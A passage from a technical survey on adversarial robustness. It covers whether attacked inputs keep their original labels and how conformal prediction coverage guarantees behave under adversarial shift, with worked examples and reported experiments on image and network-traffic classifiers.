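They tested the idea by training small neural networks on extra points drawn at random from these balls. On one synthetic dataset, the network misclassified 4% of inputs, compared with 9.5% for the best fixed radius and 21% without extra points. On six small real datasets, the adaptive radius gave the lowest or joint-lowest classification error on all six, but the lowest adaptive error on only two. The evidence about attacks is limited because, on the synthetic data, they estimated the adaptive error from ten random points per ball and did not search for the worst point. They also trained with c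 = 2/3, which allows balls with different labels to overlap. A later version of the work, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), likewise recommends choosing the radius from the data.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace the ball with a region of any shape. The region around x contains every point that is closer to x than to any natural input whose most probable label differs from x's or is tied. Their "neighborhood preserving" classifier gives each natural input its most probable label and every other point the label of the nearest natural input. They prove that its accuracy under attacks within these regions equals the Bayes classifier's ordinary accuracy.

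For example, let inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let label 1 have probability x at input x, so the most probable label changes at 0.5. The region around 0.9 extends down to 0.7, halfway to the boundary, and the region around 0.6 extends down only to 0.55. These regions are smaller than they need to be, since the best classifier gives the same answer all the way down to 0.5. This conflicts with a theorem in the paper that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions at every input.

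Drawing these regions exactly requires knowing where natural inputs occur and which label is most probable at each. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the k closest training points, can learn the ideal classifier from enough data. For ordinary accuracy, k has to grow with the number of training points n, but more slowly than n. For robustness, k must also grow faster than log n, because the vote has to be right throughout each region. Some kernel methods also learn the ideal classifier, but some histogram methods don't.

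These guarantees require a lot of data in high dimensions and assume that distance is a good guide to the label. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an input can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to other examples of its own class. Labelling the input by its nearest training image would then give the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues described this problem, noting that a distance that always gives the right neighbours would already solve the classification task.

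### The case for a fixed radius

Fixed-radius scores avoid these estimates. Anyone with the model, the test set and the attack can reproduce the result, and every model faces the same set of allowed perturbations. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) explains that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound. The gap between them limits how much the attack can have missed. Neither bound requires a label oracle. When labels record a fact about the input's source, such as whether network traffic is malicious, the carried-over label is also the right one.

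For photographs, the main argument for assuming that perturbations preserve labels is that the usual radius is small compared with the distance between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual radius ε |
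|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, so an attacker limited to the usual radius ε cannot turn two of these images from different classes into the same image. The SVHN training figure excludes three of the 73,257 images, because one image appeared twice with different labels and another was very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases.

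Yang and colleagues prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearest class has perfect robust accuracy at radius r. An input starts at least 2r from every other class, so after a move of at most r, it is still within r of its own class and at least r from the others. They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these datasets, and that the trade-off comes from current training methods. They acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full distributions, but argue that closer pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

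This is a good argument that carried-over labels are achievable, but it doesn't show that they are correct, and on MNIST some are not. Training digits from different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so an attacker with a radius of 0.3 can't make two of them meet, even by moving both for a total of 0.6. Yet Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand within that radius and changed the label people gave to 26% of them. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy would be wrong about all of those digits. The adaptive radius has the same problem. With c = 1/2 in the ℓ∞ norm, it would be at least 0.368 for every training digit, which is larger than the radius at which these labels changed.

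CIFAR-10 has more room, since the usual radius is less than a sixth of the smallest distance. But in their recount, Bartoldson and colleagues still found about 280 attacked images that most labellers put in a new class. Class separation makes label changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Some later work relies on it anyway. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats separation as a general property of real image datasets, and *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses it to evaluate robustness to random corruption.

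A practical compromise is to keep the fixed-radius score and estimate ρ separately. Annotators would relabel a random sample of the attacked inputs, including those where the model's prediction matched the original label. If they find no changed labels among 300, ρ is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound then limits how much the score on those attacked inputs could change if the reassigned labels were used, but it doesn't cover a worst-case attacker who targets the reassigned labels.

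### What recent benchmarks check

Researchers still use preset radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, and 41.4% to 61.9% on chest X-rays at radii between 0.5 and 1.0.

In other recent work, people check the attacked inputs. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified images covered by geometric masks, with 25 images at each difficulty level. Their accuracy was above 93% at every level, so label changes and mistakes together account for less than 7% of answers. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for human evaluation of unrestricted adversarial examples, whose changes are not limited to a fixed radius.

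For programming tasks, *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) manually checked 381 of 38,692 altered problem descriptions and code samples. Most alterations preserved the meaning, but the more aggressive text attacks risked changing it. A sample of this size can estimate the overall share of alterations that changed the meaning to within about 5 percentage points. Many differences between models are smaller than that, so such a check can reveal a badly flawed benchmark but is too imprecise to confirm the ranking of models with close scores.

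These checks look for perturbations that change the label when they shouldn't, but few benchmarks test whether a model changes its answer when it should. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations under which a model keeps its original answer, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations also helps against these large ones. Results on the digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that it can make models worse at noticing label changes, since adversarially trained networks recognised fewer of the new labels than an undefended one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which includes an online experiment with people, makes a related point in its title.

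*EST-PRM*, the test of models that grade mathematical reasoning, has one of the more careful procedures. Its annotators didn't know which attack had produced a solution or how the models had scored it, and they agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82). Removing the invalid solutions left 4,687 of 5,000. Most of those removed came from attacks that reordered steps and broke the dependencies between them. As with the parcels, after removing an invalid input we still don't know whether a valid change to the same solution would also have fooled the model.

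## Which label a coverage guarantee covers

A conformal prediction set has to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. After an attack, the true label can mean either the one carried over from the original input or the one reassigned to the perturbed input, and methods that restore the guarantee differ in which of the two they cover.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and n labelled examples that the model has not seen, called the calibration set. It also needs a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when the label y fits the input x badly according to the model. A common choice is −log p(y|x), where p is the model's probability for the label. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the method has four steps, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) set out in *Theoretical Foundations of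 Conformal Prediction*:

1. Train the model on separate data and choose the score.
2. Compute the score of every calibration example with its own label.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input x, output every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. With fewer than nine examples at the same α, k is larger than n, so the method has to output every label.

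To prove coverage, suppose the calibration examples and the test example (X, Y) are exchangeable. One fixed function computes all n + 1 scores, so the scores are exchangeable too. The test score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability. When the test score is among the k smallest, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it is no larger than q and the set contains Y.

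The proof assumes nothing about the model. A bad model still has the guaranteed coverage, but its prediction sets are large. The coverage probability is an average over test inputs and calibration sets, so coverage can be lower for a particular class or kind of input.

The second sentence of the proof is false when an attack changes only the test inputs. The calibration scores stay the same, but the test score changes from s(X, Y) to s(X', Y), so the n + 1 scores are no longer exchangeable. If the score is −log p(y|x), it is the loss that a standard attack maximises, so the attack pushes the test score towards the top of the ranking. For a reassigned label Y\*, the score s(X', Y\*) isn't exchangeable with the calibration scores either, because X' comes from a different distribution, but it may rise much less.

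### Reweighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction, a method from 2019, keeps the clean calibration data but gives more weight to examples that resemble the test inputs. Let w(x) be the density of attacked inputs at x divided by the density of clean inputs there. Each calibration example gets a weight proportional to w(Xᵢ), the test input gets one proportional to w(x'), and all n + 1 weights sum to 1. The new threshold is the smallest score such that the weights of the calibration examples at or below it total at least 1 − α.

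Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this reweighting restores coverage of 1 − α if the test inputs follow the new P(X) and their labels follow the old P(Y|X). For an attack, the guarantee covers the reassigned label. It extends to the carried-over label only if the attack leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, because reweighting can change how common an input is in the calibration data but not the mix of labels at that input.

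The same textbook proves a version for any shift, in which the weights are ratios of joint densities, P'(x, y)/P(x, y). These weights do restore coverage of the carried-over label, but to compute them we would have to know how the attack changed the relationship between inputs and labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore consider the method practical mainly for covariate shift and label shift, where the ratio depends on x alone or on y alone.

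Both versions also need clean data wherever attacked inputs can fall. If all inputs sit at −2 and +2 and an attacker moves them to −1 and +1, there are no calibration examples at the new locations to reweight. If clean examples there are merely rare, the test input can receive more than a share α of the total weight. No finite threshold is then high enough, and the set contains every label. This would probably happen often with images like those in the PixelDefend experiment, which were far less likely than clean ones under a model of natural images.

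### Calibrating on attacked data

Another option is to attack the calibration examples as well. If the map T perturbs the test input, we apply T to every calibration example and take the threshold from the scores of the perturbed examples. Applying one fixed map to n + 1 exchangeable examples leaves them exchangeable, so the original proof works again, whether T changed P(X), P(Y|X) or both.

The labels on the calibration data determine which label the prediction sets cover. The guarantee applies to carried-over labels if the perturbed calibration inputs keep their original labels, and to reassigned labels if annotators relabel those inputs. A calibration set can have only a few hundred examples, so relabelling it is often affordable, unlike relabelling a training set.

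The weakness is that T must be the attack that test inputs will face. Exchangeability fails again if the attacker uses a different algorithm or a larger radius. It also fails if the attacker adapts to the new threshold, because the attack on the test input then depends on the calibration data through the threshold and is no longer the map T used in calibration.

### Raising the threshold by the largest possible change

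Worst-case methods don't assume a particular attack. Suppose that no permitted perturbation changes the score of any label by more than Δ:

|s(x', y) − s(x, y)| ≤ Δ whenever ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

The prediction set at x' contains every label y with s(x', y) ≤ q + Δ, where q is the threshold from the clean calibration data. Coverage follows from the test example's score before the attack, which satisfies s(X, Y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, s(X', Y) ≤ q + Δ, so the set at X' contains Y.

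This argument makes no assumption about P'(Y|X). The attacker can use the label, move both classes to the same point, or swap them. The attacker can also know q, because the inequality holds for every point in the ball at once. The guarantee covers the carried-over label, because Y is the label of the original input.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) defines robust coverage as the probability that the set at the perturbed input x' contains the label of the original input x. The paper describes indistinguishable perturbations as label-preserving, but its proof doesn't use this property. The set at x' includes a label if the label's score could pass the clean threshold somewhere within ε of x'. Since x is one of those points, the set at x' contains every label in the ordinary set at x.

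It is hard to find a useful Δ directly for a neural network. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Gendler and colleagues that avoids this problem by smoothing the score. The method starts with a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the label fits, computes it on many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and averages the scores. If the input moves by an ℓ2 distance of r, the inverse normal distribution function of this average changes by at most r/σ. For example, if r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, an average of 0.5 can rise no higher than 0.69 and fall no lower than 0.31.

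Zargarbashi and colleagues use the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average, which gives tighter bounds and so smaller prediction sets. They also extend the method to binary data such as graphs, and correct for the error from using a finite number of noisy copies.

### Coverage of the reassigned label

Let ρ be the probability that the reassigned label Y\* differs from the carried-over label Y. If a set misses Y\*, then either it misses Y too or the two labels differ. For a worst-case method, the first event has probability at most α and the second has probability ρ. The coverage of the reassigned label is therefore at least

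1 − α − ρ

The loss can be as large as ρ. The earlier example with points at −2 and +2 shows this when the true boundary is 1.5 and the score is −yx. Every clean score is −2, and a perturbation of up to 1 changes the score by at most 1, so the worst-case set at x' contains y if yx' ≥ 1. An attacker moves the inputs at +2 to +1, where the set is {+1} but the true label is −1. The sets then contain every carried-over label but only half of the reassigned ones, so the loss is one half, which equals ρ.

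When labels are random, coverage depends only on the probability of each label at x', so we can pair the two labels of each input so that they disagree as rarely as possible. Then ρ is the average total variation distance between P'(Y|x') and P(Y|x'), as in the bound for robustness scores.

In the human audit of CIFAR-10, most labellers chose a new class for about 280 of the 10,000 attacked images. If an attack on prediction sets changed labels at that rate, a guarantee of 90% coverage for carried-over labels would imply at least 87% coverage for the labels people give the attacked images. At the 88% rate found for MNIST digits altered by hand at ε = 0.4, the guaranteed coverage would be only 2%. Neither audit involved prediction sets, so an attack on prediction sets could change labels at a different rate.

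If we know ρ is below α, we can run the worst-case method with α − ρ in place of α. For the CIFAR-10 rate, that means aiming for about 93% coverage to be sure of 90%. This protects against attacks that change at most a share ρ of labels. To protect against every attack within the radius, ρ must be the share of inputs that lie within ε of the true boundary, which is usually larger.

### The Gaussian example at 90% coverage

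The two overlapping normal classes from the worked examples show how much these guarantees can differ. Suppose the model knows the true label probabilities and the calibration set is large enough to ignore sampling error. The score −yx ranks labels in the same order as −log P(y|x). On clean data, yx is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and it is at least −0.28 for 90% of examples. The prediction set therefore contains y when yx ≥ −0.28. It contains both labels when x is between −0.28 and 0.28, which happens for 14% of clean inputs. For all other inputs, it contains only the label that matches the sign of x.

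An attacker with ε = 1 moves every input towards the other class. The mean of yx' falls to 0, and coverage of the carried-over label falls to 61%. If we redraw the labels from the clean P(Y|X), the same sets cover 87% of them.

We can compute the exact weights for weighted conformal prediction because we know both input densities. The ratio of attacked to clean density is 1.65 at zero and 0.44 at −2 and +2. The weighted method therefore gives more weight to the ambiguous inputs near zero, and the condition for including y loosens to yx' ≥ −0.38. This restores 90% coverage for the redrawn labels but gives only 65% for the carried-over ones, even though the weights are exact. At x' = 1, for example, 88% of the calibration examples have label +1, compared with 50% of the attacked inputs.

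Moving x by at most 1 changes yx by at most 1, so the worst-case method's set contains y when yx' ≥ −1.28.

| Method | Includes y when yx' is at least | Coverage, carried-over | Coverage, reassigned | Sets with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | −0.28 | 61% | 87% | 22% |
| Weighted by input density | −0.38 | 65% | 90% | 30% |
| Worst-case | −1.28 | 90% | 99% | 80% |

At ε = 1 the attacked input contains no information about the carried-over label, so a set with one label is right only half the time. Any method that covers this label 90% of the time therefore needs an average of at least 1.8 labels per set. The worst-case method uses exactly 1.8, so the 80% is not a flaw in that method. The weighted method needs only 1.3 because it covers a different label, which is easier to predict.

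Calibrating on data from the same attack gives the one of these thresholds that matches the labels used. With carried-over labels the threshold is −1.28, the same as for the worst-case method, because this attack moves every input the full distance in the most damaging direction. With relabelled calibration data it is −0.38. Weights based on the joint density also give −1.28, with an example at yx = −1 getting about seven times the weight of one at yx = 1.

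The methods differ more when the attack isn't the one we expected. If we calibrate on an attack with ε = 0.5 and face one with ε = 1, the prediction sets cover 78% of carried-over labels. Worst-case sets built for ε = 1 cover at least 90% of carried-over labels under any attack within that radius, but on clean data they cover 99% and are larger than necessary.

At ε = 2 the classes swap places, so P(X) is the same as before the attack. Every weight based on input density is therefore 1, and the weighted method makes no correction. Its coverage is 24% for carried-over labels and 90% for reassigned labels.

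All of these attacks target the carried-over label. An attacker who wants the ordinary sets to miss the reassigned label would instead push inputs to just outside the band from −0.28 to 0.28, where the sets contain one label and the other label still has a probability of 36%. With ε = 1, the attacker can bring 60% of inputs to the edges of the band and the rest closer to it, which reduces coverage of reassigned labels to about 72%. This is pure covariate shift, but weighting by density can't correct for it because the attack moves more than half of the data onto two points, where the ratio of densities doesn't exist. The worst-case sets still cover at least 92% of reassigned labels under any attack, because the labels they leave out never have a probability above about 7%.

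That last result depends on the model's probabilities being the true ones. If the model is inaccurate, the general bound of 1 − α − ρ may be the only guarantee we have. In this example ρ is about 28%, so the bound is only 62% for the worst-case sets, whose actual coverage is 99%.

### Small moves for everyone and large changes for a few

Some theories of conformal prediction allow the joint distribution to shift without specifying which factor changes. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows every data point, meaning an input together with its label, to move by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of the data to change in any way. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball around P is the set of distributions that these changes can produce.

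An attack that moves each input within the radius and carries over its label uses only the first allowance, so the attacked distribution is in the ball even if ρ = 0. P(Y|X) can still change, for example when the attacker swaps two nearby inputs. If we reassign the labels, the data points whose labels change use the second allowance. The fraction ρ in the theory is then the same ρ as above, the probability that the carried-over and reassigned labels differ.

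The theory works on scores instead of images, which makes the calculation simple. If moving a data point by ε changes its score by at most Δ, the worst possible coverage at a threshold t is

F(t − Δ) − ρ

where F(t) is the share of clean scores that are no larger than t. Setting t = q + Δ gives 1 − α − ρ, the bound for the reassigned label. To keep coverage at 1 − α, Aolaritei and colleagues take the clean quantile at level 1 − α + ρ instead of 1 − α and then add Δ. A small correction accounts for the finite calibration set.

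The method can therefore handle label changes only if ρ is smaller than α. Otherwise the changed data points alone could account for all the permitted errors, so the required quantile reaches 100% and no useful threshold remains. In the Gaussian example, ρ is 28% and α is 10%, so under the theory every set would contain both labels. This is far too cautious for those classes, but the ball also contains distributions in which the changed labels are the ones that the sets leave out.

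With ε = 0, only the arbitrary changes remain, and ρ is the total variation distance between the clean and attacked joint distributions. This distance is 38% for the Gaussian attack at ε = 1, so the guaranteed coverage of the ordinary sets is 52%, not far below the actual 61%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a related bound that allows a different fixed weight for each calibration example. Such weights help when some examples resemble the test data more than others, as recent data often do in a time series. Every example in a clean calibration sample differs from the attacked distribution to the same extent, so unequal weights don't help here.

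Unlike weighting, the Lévy–Prokhorov approach works without clean data where attacked inputs fall, but it requires values for ε and ρ. In experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, Aolaritei and colleagues added random noise to the test images and replaced 1% to 5% of the test labels, so they knew ρ. They multiplied the noise level by 2 to convert it into a change in the score, because this factor worked in practice and the constant they could estimate from the data gave a loose bound. A factor of 2 is reasonable for random noise, but it may be too small for an attacker who searches for the directions in which the score changes fastest.

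Zargarbashi and colleagues make a similar correction, but start from the assumption that an attacker has flipped up to k labels in the calibration set. Their method finds the lowest quantile of conformity scores (which, unlike the scores below, are high when a label fits) that is consistent with k flips, and this gives the largest prediction sets. We can use the same idea to cover reassigned labels when we calibrate on attacked inputs with carried-over labels. Suppose at most 28 of 999 carried-over labels are wrong. The correct threshold is the 900th smallest score under the reassigned labels, and changing 28 scores can't raise it above the 928th smallest observed score. Using the 928th therefore guarantees 90% coverage of reassigned labels without relabelling all the data, provided that no more than 28 labels are wrong.

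### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, estimate how much each part of a joint shift contributes to the loss of coverage. They study regression, where the label is a number and the score is the distance between the prediction and the label. Their coverage gap is the difference between the coverage on calibration data and the coverage on test data at the same threshold. They bound it by

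√(2 L W)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of scores and L is the highest density of the calibration scores. In one dimension, W is the area between the two cumulative curves.

To separate the two kinds of shift, they insert a third distribution that combines the new inputs with the old rule for labels. For an attack, this is the distribution of perturbed inputs with reassigned labels. The distance from the clean scores to the attacked ones is at most the sum of two parts:

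- the distance from the clean scores to the scores with reassigned labels, which comes from covariate shift,
- the distance from the scores with reassigned labels to those with carried-over labels, which comes from concept shift.

Weighting by input density removes the covariate part and leaves the concept part. The same division works for the Gaussian classes. At ε = 1 the whole distribution of scores shifts by 1, so W is 1. The covariate part is about 0.40 and the concept part about 0.61, which helps explain why perfect weights recover so little of the lost coverage. The bound is loose here, allowing a gap of 89 percentage points when the actual gap is 29.

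Weighting can make coverage worse, because the two parts can change coverage in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues found this on one of their six datasets, a record of traffic speeds in Seattle. The same happens with the Gaussian classes at ε = 3. The attack then moves most inputs further from zero, where the clean labels are nearly certain, so the weighted method makes its sets smaller. But almost all the carried-over labels there are the opposite of what the clean data suggest, and their coverage drops from 4% to less than 1%.

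Xu and colleagues reduce the concept part by adding a penalty to the model's training loss. The penalty grows with the distance remaining after weighting, measured on several training sources. The resulting sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method, but their coverage can fall below 1 − α. The penalty therefore reduces the effect of label changes but doesn't guarantee coverage under them. The method also assumes that the test data are an unknown mixture of the training sources. An attacked distribution would rarely be such a mixture unless some of the sources contained similar attacks.

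*Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, extends the analysis to coverage at each individual input. The method learns an invertible map that takes test data back to the calibration distribution, builds a prediction set there and translates the set back. For an attack that depends on the input alone and never sends two inputs to the same point, this amounts to undoing the perturbation. But the map has to transform the input without using its label, so it can't reverse an attack that sends inputs from both classes to the same point, as in the Gaussian example.

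## Coverage measured under attack

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, tested prediction sets that should contain the true label 90% of the time. They calibrated the sets on clean images, attacked the test images with projected gradient descent, a standard attack, and counted how often the sets still contained the original label.

| Dataset | Network | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy, clean / attacked | Coverage under attack |
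|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 89.9% / 26.7% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 71.0% / 12.2% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 75.7% / 19.6% | 38.0% |

On CIFAR-10, coverage is almost the same as accuracy. A network that is 90% accurate needs only about one label per prediction set to reach 90% coverage, so when an attack makes its top answer wrong, the set usually misses the true label too.

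Gendler and colleagues don't report checking whether the original labels still applied, but at these radii the labels almost certainly did. A perturbation of size 0.125, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 0.6/255, less than one step of an 8-bit file. The attack still reduced coverage by 63 percentage points, and it is pure covariate shift if what people see in the picture determines the label. Gendler and colleagues instead describe it as "a full distributional shift", in contrast to earlier work on covariate shift. Their coverage figures are compatible with both descriptions.

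The repair smooths the score and raises the threshold. Smoothing alone brought coverage to between 87% and 88%, and raising the threshold brought it slightly above 90%. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, however, the repaired sets contained about 9 of the 10 labels. Networks trained on noisy images gave much smaller sets, but at the noise levels in the main experiments, their accuracy on clean images fell to 75% on CIFAR-10, 51% on CIFAR-100 and 61% on ImageNet.

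In *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023) found that the repair's coverage on CIFAR-100 was far above its target, so its sets were larger than necessary. Their alternative is designed to maintain coverage under most perturbations within the radius instead of all of them. This allows smaller sets, but an attacker can look for the perturbations it leaves out.

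The radii were also small by the standards of attack research. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) note in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* that the usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, four times as large. They tested the smoothing repair at that radius and two other conformal methods at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Coverage was good, but with ordinary networks the sets contained almost every label. On clean images, the sets from the same networks averaged 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100.

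Adversarial training made the sets useful again. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, sets averaging 2.5 labels covered 93% of the original labels on CIFAR-10, and sets averaging 14.3 labels covered 92% on CIFAR-100. A more robust classifier did not always give smaller sets. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, one variant of adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 43.4% to 44.6% but also raised the average set size from 23.7 to 28.9 labels.

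Some of the original labels may no longer have been correct in these experiments. The human audit of CIFAR-10 used the same attack and radius, though with a different model, and found that some labels had changed.

### Calibrating on attacked images

Qian and Xing (ICML 2026) attack both the calibration and test images. They study what happens when the two attacks differ in strength, because the defender doesn't know how strong the test attack will be.

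A simplified version of their argument treats the effect of an attack as proportional to its strength. Let s be the amount by which the attack raises the score of the true label per unit of strength, and let g be the density of calibration scores near the threshold. Attacking the calibration images raises the threshold by s·ε_cal, while attacking the test image raises its score by s·ε_test. Therefore

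coverage ≈ 1 − α − g·s·(ε_test − ε_cal)

Coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack and falls with the strength of the test attack. If coverage may deviate from its target by up to β, the test attack can be up to β/(g·s) stronger or weaker than the calibration attack. Changing ε_cal shifts this range of acceptable test attacks but doesn't change its width.

Qian and Xing tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained a vision transformer and a convolutional network, aimed for 90% coverage, and used the one-step fast gradient sign method in training, calibration and testing. The results below are for the vision transformer.

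With mild adversarial training at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the results follow the formula closely. At a test attack of 12/255, coverage was 87.8% with a calibration attack of 8/255 and 92.8% with one of 16/255. Qian and Xing give 87% to 93% as an example of an acceptable band. Coverage stayed within it for test attacks from 4/255 to 12/255 after calibration at 8/255, and from 12/255 to 21/255 after calibration at 16/255. (Their experiments use a narrower band of 88% to 92%, which gives ranges of 6/255 to 11/255 and 14/255 to 20/255.)

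Stronger adversarial training usually made the sets much smaller. The table shows the average number of labels per set when the calibration and test attacks were both 8/255. Coverage was between 89% and 92% in every case.

| Dataset | Number of classes | No adversarial training | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
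| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 160 | 178 | 136 |

The averages below 1 mean that some sets were empty. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training had no consistent effect, and the sets still contained most of the labels.

The formula fails for the CIFAR-10 network trained at 12/255. After calibration at 8/255, its coverage was only 71% under the weakest test attack (2/255) and 92% under the strongest (14/255). A defender who calibrates on a strong attack to be safe may therefore get worse coverage under a weak one.

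This looks like the label leaking described earlier, which also involved fast-gradient-sign perturbations. After calibration at 16/255, the same network covered 90% of labels under a 16/255 test attack with an average of 1.03 labels per set, so it must have classified most of those images correctly. The most robust model in Bartoldson and colleagues' audit classified 74% of images correctly under a stronger attack at half that radius. An attack with many steps, which is harder to recognise, would probably reduce the network's coverage considerably. Leaking changes P(Y|X) only for images whose label is otherwise uncertain.

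Qian and Xing measure coverage against the original labels throughout and do not describe any relabelling. This matters little for MNIST, where their largest perturbation is 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the radii at which Tramèr and colleagues changed digits. It matters more for CIFAR-10, where the attacks go up to 22/255, almost three times the radius at which the human audit found changed labels. A one-step attack is less likely than AutoAttack to change what a picture shows, but these experiments don't show how many of the original labels still applied.

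They also report that the smoothing repair lost its coverage on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. This doesn't contradict the repair's guarantee, because a perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, or 14 times the radius that Gendler and colleagues used for this dataset.

### Network traffic that an intruder can alter

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* fine-tunes language models to assign network traffic to one of five classes. Each input describes a flow, which is one exchange between two machines, using features such as duration and the number of packets in each direction. The attacker can alter only the features the sender controls.

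The main experiment uses random perturbations that don't target the model. The target coverage is 95%, with 300 flows for calibration and 300 for testing, and the results are averages over three samples. The table shows coverage for one of the models, LLaMA3-8B, at the smaller of two perturbation sizes.

| Dataset | Clean calibration | Clean calibration, reweighted | Calibration on perturbed flows |
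|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Calibrating on perturbed flows restored coverage on all three datasets, but the prediction sets were informative only on HIKARI-2021, where they contained about one label. On CIC-IDS-2018, the sets averaged 4.2 of the five labels. A stronger attack on that dataset tried 20 perturbations per flow and kept the one that most reduced the model's confidence in the original label. It lowered coverage again, to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B.

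This study computes every figure using the original labels. Its rules keep the altered features within realistic limits and recompute the features that depend on them, so that totals, averages and rates agree. The rules make each row consistent, but the study states explicitly that they don't guarantee anyone could send such traffic. It also doesn't report a test of whether the altered traffic would still do harm. For example, a flood with most of its packets removed may no longer overwhelm its target, even if every number in the row is consistent.

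So the limits don't guarantee that a malicious flow stays malicious. A label that records who sent the traffic would stay correct after any change, but one that records whether the attack works might not. Researchers could require each change to preserve the label by applying it to real traffic, replaying the modified traffic against a test machine, and keeping the change only if the attack still works.

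The study calls the shift covariate shift, but the results don't establish this. Under covariate shift, reweighting with accurate weights should restore coverage, but here it mostly failed. The study attributes the failure to the weights, because clean and perturbed flows overlap so little that a few calibration examples receive almost all the weight. On RT-IoT2022 at the larger perturbation size, coverage varied widely across the three samples (16%, 73% and 64%), which supports this explanation.

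A change in P(Y|X) could also have contributed if the random perturbations mixed flows with different label probabilities. The study doesn't measure whether they did.

Its second method gives the model only the features Z that the attacker can't change, either directly or through other features. The attack changes neither Z nor the original label Y, so the joint distribution of Z and Y stays the same, even if P(Y|X) changes for the full set of features X. The usual coverage guarantee then holds against any attack that stays within the assumed limits.

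The study tested this method on RT-IoT2022 with the stronger attack. When the models used all features, coverage fell from nearly 95% to less than 1%. When they used only the protected features, no perturbation changed the text the models received, so coverage stayed the same. However, using only these features lowered accuracy on clean traffic from over 99% to between 86% and 92%.

When only the features that the attacker controls directly were removed, the attack still reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Some of the remaining features, such as rates, depend on the removed ones. The study identified these dependent features by randomly changing features and checking which others changed, so it could have missed a dependency that those changes didn't trigger.

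### Peer pressure on language models

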